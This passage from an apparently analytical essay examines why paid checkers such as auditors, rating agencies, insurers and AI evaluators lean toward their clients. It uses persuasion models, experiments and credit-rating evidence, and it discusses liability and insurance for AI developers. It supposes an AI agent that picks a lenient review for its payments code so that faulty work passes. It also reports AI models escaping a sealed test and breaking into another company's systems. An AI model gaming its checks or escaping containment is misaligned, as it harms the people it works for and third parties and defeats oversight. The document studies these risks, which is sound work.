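- Of the 70 innocent defendants, it incriminates 30 and clears 40.

An incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, though she knows only 30 are guilty.

The judge also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why. She convicts because, given the result, acquitting is no more likely to be right. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 40 defendants it clears and the 30 guilty ones she convicts, which is again 70. The investigation gains the prosecutor 60 convictions without making the judge's decisions more accurate.

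The prosecutor's advantage shrinks as the judge's standard rises. The share of defendants he can get convicted equals the share who are guilty divided by the certainty she requires, which here is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent. If she required 90 percent certainty, he could get convictions in only a third of cases, and about one in ten of those convicted would be innocent.

The agent with the payments code could try the same thing. It could choose a review that passes all sound code and as much faulty code as the owner will tolerate, then truthfully report the method and verdict to her. Publishing every result would not help her, because the problem is what the agent chose to test.

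The prosecutor in the example can tune the investigation precisely, whereas a real agent chooses from the few reviews for sale. He also knows no more than the judge at the start. If he knew who was guilty, his choice of a weak test could reveal what he knew, as a choice of reviewer can in Gill and Sgroi's model. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes a model in which a researcher does have private information and can use it to select who enters a medical trial, who receives the treatment or which results to report.

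Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other kind of communication with a rational reader. The 60 percent is therefore the most a prosecutor could achieve against this judge.

The judge can recover some of the loss by finding out more for herself. An incriminating result leaves her evenly balanced between convicting and acquitting, so even a little more evidence would improve her decisions. The problem disappears if the two parties' interests are close enough. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist funds a study for a politician who wants the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist prefers a weighted average of that policy and a fixed policy of his own. He does best to fund a study that reveals the whole truth if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and to fund none if it has less.

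A slanted study is never the best choice in that example, yet industries seem to fund many. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real interests differ from those in the example. Either of the first two would leave readers worse off than the prosecutor model implies.

### Working for one side

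A checker may also favour its client without meaning to. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, neither good intentions nor a reward for accuracy will be enough to correct the bias.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this with 112 people in groups of four. Two members of each group played a company's buyer and seller, and the other two advised them. All four read the same information about the company. The advisers commented on their clients' valuations and recommended prices, and the buyer and seller then negotiated.

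Each adviser also gave a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. Advisers were told to be as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. Despite this reward, on average the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

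The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by about $0.1 million. These estimates account for only $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. Advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, but those with accurate valuations were no more likely than the others to do so.

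The experimenters paid some advisers a flat fee of $9, gave some a share of their client's gains, and let some receive up to $10 of future business if the client chose to give it. These differences in pay had no statistically significant effect on the private valuations. In a later experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the two sides still averaged $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients appeared less biased than the others, but that difference was not significant either.

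Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who read that an outside investor had hired them. The effect is modest, but the auditors were only imagining a client, and many were probably guarding against bias because the consent form they had just signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

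The valuation experiment is weaker evidence about professionals. The reward for accuracy was only $3, and nobody risked being sued or losing a career. The advisers had also just argued for one side in public, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some may have stuck to that position in private to appear consistent. An auditor doesn't usually start by arguing the client's case, though one who has spent months persuading a company to hire their firm may have done something similar.

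The experiment also poses a problem for the proposal simply to take away the choice of checker. The experimenters assigned the roles, so the clients had not chosen their advisers, yet the advisers took their clients' side even when paid a flat fee. Assigning an auditor by lot might therefore achieve little if the auditor came to see the company as its client, although field evidence on assigned auditors is a better test of that than a laboratory game.

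This kind of bias needs room for judgment. Accounting rules did not clearly settle the auditors' cases, and the value of a private company is always debatable. A reviewer has much less to interpret when a simulation either charges the customer twice or doesn't.

### Discounting the verdict

Defenders of choice reasonably reply that readers can take the source into account. Investors who know that the issuer picked the rating agency can pay less for the bond. This gives the issuer the same reason Jensen and Meckling's owner has to seek a more independent check.

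Investors discount upward-biased ratings to some extent. In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund (2019) found that corporate bonds with such ratings are more likely to default or be downgraded, and that investors demand higher yields on them.

Discounting fully corrects for a bias that preserves the differences between good and bad work. If agencies raise every rating by one grade, an investor who knows this can subtract a grade to recover the unbiased rating.

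Shopping is harder to undo. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 jobs are faulty and the three reviewing services always pass sound code. A single review lets 10 faulty jobs through, while picking the most favorable of three verdicts lets through about 24. An owner who knows that the agent shops will correctly estimate that 2.5 percent of approved jobs are faulty, rather than 1 percent, and she can pay less for the work. But she can't tell which approved jobs are faulty, and if each fault does $1,000 of damage, the 14 extra ones still add $14,000. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* reaches a similar conclusion about bonds. Investors allow for the bias in the price, but they learn less from the ratings, so money goes to the wrong projects.

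In other cases the information cannot be recovered. If the agent skipped the check, nobody has it, and if every bond has a top rating, no adjustment will separate the good bonds from the bad. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model already discounts the evidence perfectly and still gains nothing from it.

Even where discounting could work, people often do it badly. In an experiment by Montanari and Nunnari (*Audi Alteram Partem*, 2023), participants consulted sources that told the truth when they knew it and otherwise reported whatever they favoured. A report that went against a source's preference therefore had to be true, while one that matched it might reflect only that preference. Participants trusted the matching reports too much and the opposing ones too little. A reader who made the same mistakes with a checker chosen by the client would trust its approvals too much and its objections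 too little.

Missing information causes similar trouble. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, some senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. These senders disclosed more bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything left out, especially if they revealed only one of the two. The receivers did not become more suspicious, so a sender who realised this could safely hide more.

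Disclosing the conflict of interest may not solve the problem. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors cannot accurately allow for a conflict that an auditor discloses, and that disclosure could make the auditor more biased.

Discounting also protects only people who can change the terms of a deal. A bond investor can demand a higher yield, and a shop owner can pay less for code she doubts. Someone who doubts an AI model's safety evaluation has no such option if the danger is that a stranger will use the model to build a weapon. The developer can release the model anyway, and even people who never buy or use it bear the risk.

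## The case for making the checker pay for its mistakes

A third group of reformers would worry less about who picks the checker than about what it loses when it is wrong. If a rating agency had to repay part of what investors lost on a bond it had wrongly called safe, a lenient rating would cost it money no matter who had hired it. In the formula for reputation, a checker makes more money by being honest when *g* < *p* × *L*, where *L* is only the future income it would lose if disgraced. Making the checker pay for the damage as well increases *L*, possibly by a lot.

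### Suing the checker

The oldest method is the lawsuit. An investor who loses money by relying on false audited accounts sues the auditor. If the court finds the auditor at fault, the auditor pays damages, which should make other auditors more careful about approving doubtful accounts.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Ronen (2006) argued in *A proposed corporate governance reform* that the threat of damages deters auditors very little because their clients in effect pay them for the risk. Suppose a false opinion adds $10 million to an auditor's expected damages but lets the company sell its shares for $30 million more than they are worth. The company can pay the auditor an extra $15 million in fees over the years, and both profit. Heavier penalties raise the price of a false opinion, but a client with enough to gain will still pay it. Ronen also thought that very heavy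 penalties could drive auditors out of the business, or make them so cautious that they withheld any judgment they could not prove.

When AI causes harm, it is unclear whom the victim should sue. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does damage. An evaluator that had only approved the model would be further removed from the harm than either of them.

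### The limit set by capital

A court can't collect more than the checker has. Suppose leniency adds a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. If the checker had to pay in full, leniency would cost it $10 million on average, so a client worth $2 million could not tempt it. But a checker with $50 million of capital can lose only $50 million, so leniency costs it $0.5 million on average, which is less than the client is worth. Lawyers call a party in this position *judgment-proof*.

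This checker would need more than $200 million of capital before honesty became more profitable than dishonesty, or more than $400 million if victims won only half their cases. It also has no reason to care how large a disaster is once the damage passes $50 million. A precaution that cut the possible loss from $1 billion to $100 million would save the public $9 million on average but save the checker nothing.

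### A deposit paid in advance

One way to ensure that the checker can pay is to collect the money before the verdict. The checker gives a deposit to a neutral party, who returns it after a fixed period unless someone proves the verdict false. If someone does, the money goes to the victim or to whoever found the error. Catastrophe bonds work similarly. In the version that AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes for AI developers, a separate company holds investors' money as collateral and releases it if a defined catastrophe occurs. Unlike the checker, these investors have not examined anything.

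A deposit deters a false verdict only if it exceeds the checker's gain from that verdict divided by the chance that the verdict can be proved false. If a reviewing service earns $3 by approving bad payments code, and the shop owner can prove one false approval in 20, the deposit must be more than $60. Tying up $60 for three months costs the service $1.20 if it could otherwise earn 8 percent a year, which adds 40 percent to the price of the review. For the $2 million client, with a one in ten chance of proof, the deposit would have to exceed $20 million.

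Someone also has to establish whether the checker was wrong. That is easy for the shop, because payment records show whether a customer paid twice. No similar record exists to test a verdict that an AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon, and even after an attack people may disagree about whether the model helped. A simpler rule would settle claims faster, for example that the checker loses its deposit after any cyberattack by the model that does more than $100 million of damage. But a careful checker could then lose its deposit through bad luck, while a careless one could get its deposit back because its client happened to have no accidents.

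Deposits can also make checkers too strict. People discover a mistaken approval when the code fails, but if the owner throws away sound code after a rejection, nobody learns that the checker was wrong. A checker can therefore protect its deposit by rejecting any code it doubts, unless that drives away too many clients.

### Insurance for financial statements

Insurers usually have more capital than auditors or evaluators, and estimating what they may have to pay is already their business. Ronen proposed that companies stop hiring auditors and instead buy insurance that compensates investors for losses caused by false accounts. The scheme has five steps:

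1. The company asks an insurer for a quote. A risk assessor working for the insurer studies the company's business, managers and accounting controls, and the insurer offers a maximum amount of cover at a stated premium.
2. Shareholders vote for the maximum, for an amount that management recommends, or for no insurance.
3. If they vote for insurance, the insurer appoints and pays an auditor, who plans the audit together with the risk assessor.
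4. If the auditor approves the accounts, the policy takes effect and the audit opinion states the cover and the premium. If the auditor has reservations, the company gets no cover unless it negotiates new terms and publishes them.
5. If the accounts turn out to be false, an organisation that the company and insurer chose in advance claims on behalf of investors. It and the insurer pick an independent expert, who decides whether the accounts were wrong and what the error cost. The insurer pays up to the policy limit, and nobody has to prove intent.

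The auditor now works for a firm that loses money if he misses something. He probably audits several of the insurer's clients, so he could lose all of them after one bad failure. Ronen would even let the company pick its auditor from the insurer's approved list, because the company knows what expertise the job needs. His plan can return this much choice to the company because the auditor's loyalty is to the insurer.

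The published premium also shows investors how much the insurer trusts a company's accounts. If two similar companies buy the same cover and one pays three times as much, the insurer trusts that company's accounts less. A company with poor accounts can't hide the problem by going uninsured, since investors would take that as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyers do when a seller stays silent. Dontoh and Ronen later argued that companies competing for low premiums would seek out better audits.

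The scheme's weakness is that Ronen expected companies to insure only the *expected* loss from misstatements. A company with a 2 percent chance of a $500 million loss would buy $10 million of cover. After a fraud, investors would recover 2 percent of their losses, and the insurer would have little more reason to be strict than a checker with $10 million of capital. Raising the cover would undermine Ronen's argument that the insurance industry could afford the scheme, because that argument relied on modest cover.

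### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar proposal for AI in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). He objects to laws that let developers choose and pay the licensed verifiers (IVOs) that certify them, and he doubts that the threat of losing a licence would keep IVOs strict. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying.

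The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which would require it to judge AI models. The insurer would examine the developer, using its own specialists or a hired evaluation firm. It would set the premium from what it could see before any loss: the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how widely the developer deployed its models. It would charge more where the risk was unclear, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, but the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new training run or a public release of a model's weights. It could also refuse further cover until the developer fixed a fault.

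Defenders of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies the safety of electrical goods and charges the manufacturers. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it worked for fire insurers, who backed its founding in 1894. He thinks manufacturers' fees do little harm today because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand honest testing. But AI systems can hurt people who never bought them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no contract with OpenAI.

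A liability insurer pays only what the law makes its client pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore told a California working group that insurance probably won't work without legal liability. According to an essay in Noema, current American law makes AI developers liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that would have helped. An insurer may then save more by hiring good lawyers than by making the model safer. This has happened in cyber insurance, where lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards a client had, in case the information came up in court.

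### Choosing the insurer

Under Weil's proposal the developer still picks its insurer. He argues that this is safe because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much.

But a developer can shop for a low price just as it can shop for a favorable verdict. Suppose the true expected cost of covering a developer is $10 million a year, and three honest insurers estimate it at $7 million, $10 million and $13 million. If each charges its estimate, the developer buys from the first, which loses $3 million a year on average. Unlike a rating agency, that insurer bears the cost of its own error, so it has a reason to correct it. But it may take a long time to discover the error. If the loss it covers has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, during which it will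 look competitive and profitable.

Cyber insurance is the best available test, and the results are discouraging because insurers went easy on their clients even with their own money at stake. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers assessed clients with long questionnaires that often failed to show whether safeguards were set up properly. Many insurers kept using the questionnaires because they feared that closer inspection would drive clients to a competitor. Most premiums depended on a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many premiums.

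Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have since begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to require basic controls such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium, based only on the scale of a company's activity and rising with it, would slow a reckless AI industry. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but he accepts much of the sceptics' account of the history. The improvement he describes came more than 20 years after the first cyber policies.

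A large developer can avoid outside insurers by setting up a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered this. A captive that misjudges a risk loses its parent's money, so the developer is still checking itself. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout proposed making insurance against AI catastrophes compulsory and barring pure captives. He preferred a *mutual*, a single insurer owned jointly by the leading developers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) develops the idea, with members reviewing one another's incidents.

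A single mutual insurer would stop the checked parties from shopping around for a lenient checker. Members would also have good reason to watch each other, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. But the members would jointly own their checker, and they might all prefer a standard that was cheap for them to meet.

### Losses without a history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are no past claims for AI catastrophes. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any satellite losses and reactors before any meltdown, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage. Trout adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years.

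That is good evidence that insurers can judge a new risk, but they did not cover all of it. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them federal backing. The US terrorism insurance programme has another way to handle a risk with little record of past losses. Each year, according to AI Frontiers, the Treasury publishes an imagined attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

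The harder problem is that one faulty model could cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases. But an insurer with $50 million can pay its claims in the first case, while in the second a failure would leave it judgment-proof, like the checker it was supposed to improve on.

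Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover the worst cases, and notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For such risks, he would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He also suggests punitive damages for near misses, and making all leading developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. Sharing the cost would give rivals a reason to monitor each other (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

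His other answer is that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, also make catastrophes less likely. This is convincing for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, because smaller break-ins will probably come first and lead to claims. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first claim could come from a catastrophe.

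### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by declining to cover it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. CSIS found that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators this year for permission to exclude AI, and regulators have reportedly approved over 80 percent of such requests. Some insurers may never use the permission, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

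Insurers are excluding AI from policies before many claims have arrived. In October, Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described claims so far as very limited. The exclusions partly support the case for making checkers pay for their mistakes. Firms that would bear the losses are refusing to insure a risk they can't assess, whereas the rating agency in Bolton and colleagues' model approves everything. But an insurer that excludes AI leaves its client without that cover and has no reason to inspect the AI, so the public gains no check.

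CSIS blames the retreat largely on missing information, since insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It recommends licensing IVOs to check, and an essay in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need independent verification before they can cover the most advanced AI. Insurers would then depend on the same kind of organisation that Weil wants them to replace. The two plans are compatible if the insurer hires the verifier, but if the developer does, the insurer will base its price on the verdict of a verifier the developer may have chosen for its leniency.

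The cover on sale is also small. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. However much capital an insurer has, a wrong verdict can't cost it more than the policy limit. If there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, the insurer's expected loss on a $50 million policy is $0.5 million, much less than the value of a $2 million client. On a $300 million policy, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than that client is worth but less than the value of a $5 million client. A law could require $1 billion of cover, but the leading developers probably could not buy that much at present.

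## Does reputation keep a paid checker honest? Evidence from credit ratings

When a checker has too little capital for a penalty to deter it, its main reason to be honest is the business it would lose if people stopped trusting it. Credit rating agencies have faced that risk for about fifty years while bond issuers have paid them. Over that time, how they charge, whom they compete with and what they rate have all changed, and economists have measured what happened to ratings after each change.

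A credit rating is an agency's letter-grade opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, grades run from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps, or notches. Bonds rated BBB- or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "junk". John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book on railroad bonds. No regulation relied on them, and they mostly reflected public information. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that yields rose on bonds that Moody graded lower than their market price implied. Regulators later gave the grades legal force. Insurers and banks must hold more capital against lower-rated bonds, and some investors are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds. A high grade is therefore worth money to a bond's holder as well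 as its seller.

Rating agencies at first charged investors. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did so in 1974. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite the economist Lawrence White, who noted that the change came just as cheap photocopying spread in the early 1970s. Photocopying let subscribers easily pass ratings on to people who had not paid. By 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in about $212,000.

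### What changed when issuers began to pay

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P, which rated many of the same bonds, did not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

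Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase cut the yield an issuer paid by 0.1 percentage points, worth about $51,000 a year in 1974.

A general improvement in bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P might have learned more about companies once they became its clients, but better information would probably have lowered some ratings and raised others. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds that probably earned it higher fees or had weaker credit. So the new fees did affect its judgment. But the rise was modest, at a fifth of a category, and an agency with no reputation to protect would presumably have raised its ratings much more.

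### One competitor paid by issuers and another paid by investors

A new competitor can change either term on the right of the condition for honesty, *g* < *p* × *L*. It may take some of the future income (*L*) that an agency protects by being accurate, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Or it may give readers a second opinion, which strengthens that incentive by raising the chance (*p*) that they notice a false verdict. Fitch, which charges issuers, seems to have had the first effect, and Egan-Jones, which built its business on charging investors, seems to have had the second.

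Fitch was a minor agency until a series of mergers that began in 1997. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how S&P and Moody's responded to the competition between 1995 and 2006.

In a sample of 19,630 company ratings, S&P's grades were higher where Fitch had a larger share of the market. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with an increase equal to a one-notch upgrade for one company in five, or one in nine with stricter controls. Among ratings of individual bonds, which included those by Moody's, the increase was equal to a one-notch upgrade for about one bond in 17.

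The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so issuers could not have produced this result by hiding bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations.

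Whether Fitch caused the change is less certain. It might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's borrowing or profits, and they got similar results when they predicted Fitch's share from its position in 1995. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries.

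New competitors can also be stricter than the incumbent. In *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips studied S&P's entry into rating insurance companies, where A.M. Best had been the only agency. S&P required more than A.M. Best for a similar grade, and the insurers who sought its rating were stronger than others with the same grade from A.M. Best. They behaved like the sellers in Gill and Sgroi's model who choose a tough reviewer to prove that their product is good.

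Egan-Jones sold its ratings to investors, so it took little of S&P's income from issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its upgrades and downgrades carried more information. Egan-Jones may have picked companies that investors were already watching closely, which could explain some of the improvement. But the result fits the idea that an agency takes more care when its readers have an independent opinion to compare with its own.

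### Collateralized debt obligations

The agencies' worst failures involved a different product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the loans are risky. Many AAA tranches lost money in the 2008 financial crisis. Coffee (2011) wrote in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest made the crisis worse.

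Some of the failure was honest error, because a small mistake about the loans becomes a large one about the top tranche. Suppose a tranche loses money only if at least three of five loans default, and an agency believes that each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, independent of the others. The agency would then put the tranche's chance of a loss at 0.12 percent. If the true chance of default for each loan is 10 percent, the tranche's risk is 0.86 percent, about seven times higher than the agency's estimate. If the loans have a 5 percent chance of default but always default together, the tranche's risk is 5 percent, about 43 times higher than the estimate. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) make this argument in *The Economics of Structured Finance*. A careful agency that underestimated how far house prices would fall across the country at once could still have been badly wrong about thousands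 of securities.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own main model. This comparison separates honest error from leniency, because a mistake in the model can't explain why the agency departed from it. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its model supported. These additions grew over time and were largest for the CDOs whose AAA tranches were smallest under the model.

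The CDOs with large additions later suffered worse downgrades than the others, which suggests that the agency's analysts did not have good reasons to overrule the model. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. Given both the additions and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only the protection against losses that a BBB rating required.

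Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, asked whether CDO ratings were inflated because issuers shopped for the best rating or because agencies catered to issuers. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating. If issuers were only shopping, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because a single rating might be what was left after the issuer dropped a worse one. Investors assumed they were safer and paid more for them. The agencies also adjusted their own model's results upward when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

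Issuers may also have shopped for ratings, but shopping alone can't explain these results. So a rule requiring issuers to publish every rating would have done little about two agencies that had both lowered their standards.

### When one product brings in most of the income

The same agencies, with the same reputations at stake, did much better on ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) offers an explanation for the difference. In its model, reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products.

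A simplified example shows why. Suppose an honest agency earns $100 million a year, including $20 million from CDOs. It earns a fee only when it gives the grade the issuer wants, and half of the CDOs don't deserve that grade. Approving them all would bring in another $20 million a year. If doing so carries a 10 percent chance of exposure each year, and exposure would cost the agency five years' income, the expected cost is $50 million a year. That is more than the agency would gain, so it stays honest.

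Now suppose $60 million of the $100 million comes from CDOs. Approving all of them would add $60 million and still cost $50 million on average, so the agency inflates its ratings. Its total income, chance of exposure and loss if exposed are the same in both cases.

Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn think the industry's extra profits were concentrated in structured products such as CDOs. They add that a boom weakens an agency's incentive to protect its reputation if the agency expects the boom to end, because current fees are then large compared with the future income it risks losing.

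Mathis and colleagues also found that when complex products are a major source of income, an agency with a good enough reputation always inflates its ratings. Investors are therefore most exposed when they trust the agency most. The model may overstate how much a disgraced agency loses, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominated the industry after 2008. One reason is that many investors accept, and many regulations allow, only ratings from agencies that US regulators recognise.

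### Would it be better if investors paid?

Defenders of the present system point out that ratings were informative even in 2008. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that lower-rated bonds defaulted more often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. It concludes that having issuers pay gives a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors would.

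The ratings did put bonds in roughly the right order, but an investor allowed to buy only AAA bonds, or a regulator who sets capital requirements by grade, also needs each grade to reflect the right level of risk. If AAA tranches had only the protection expected of BBB, and BBB tranches only the protection expected of junk, the order would still be correct, but banks that relied on the ratings to set their capital would hold too little.

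The defenders have better evidence when they criticise the alternative, investor-paid ratings. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those of three agencies that charge issuers. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. However, Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. The issuer-paid agencies differed enough from one another that a reader cannot judge which agency to trust just by knowing who pays it.

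Investors don't always want strict ratings either. A pension fund deciding whether to buy a bond wants to know the risk, but an insurer that has already decided to buy may prefer a high rating because it can then hold the bond with less capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suggests that it was catering to investors who wanted those yields with lower capital requirements.

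### Private ratings for insurers

American life insurers now use such ratings on a large scale. Many have moved money from public bonds into private credit, meaning loans and bonds that investors arrange directly with borrowers. These investments often have a *private letter rating*, which the agency discloses only to the issuer and a few investors. Regulators mostly treat private letter ratings like public ones. An insurer with a $100 million bond rated BBB must set aside about $1.5 million of capital, less than half what it would need if the bond were rated BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

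In this arrangement, the insurer is a checked party, because state regulators use the rating to judge whether it holds enough capital to pay its policyholders, who are the principals. An insurer that pays for a private rating is therefore both the investor and a party being checked.

Life insurers' privately rated assets grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion at the end of 2025, about 12 percent of their rated bonds and loans. Most of the new ratings came from smaller agencies. According to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor, specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from roughly 2,000 in 2019, while the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 in both years. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones now supply most of the private ratings life insurers use. Egan-Jones is the agency whose arrival seems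 to have made S&P more careful.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate insurance rules, gave the first warning. Its staff looked at 109 securities that they had graded before private agencies rated them. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the staff's, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. In 17 cases, the staff had graded the security as junk and the private agency rated it investment grade.

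This sample of 109 securities probably contains more large gaps than private ratings in general, because insurers had a reason to replace the staff's grade when it was low. But replacing a low grade with a higher one is ratings shopping, and the figures suggest how much an insurer could gain by it. After the industry objected, the NAIC removed the report from its website in May 2025, explaining that others could misconstrue it (NAIC, 2025). By June 2026 it had not published a new version.

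The dispute over the report also shows why rating agencies are imperfect checks on their rivals. When Fitch used NAIC's data to argue that private ratings were lenient, KBRA accused it of trying to gain market share. Fitch answered that studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Even if Fitch is right, its commercial interest in saying so makes its criticism easy to dismiss.

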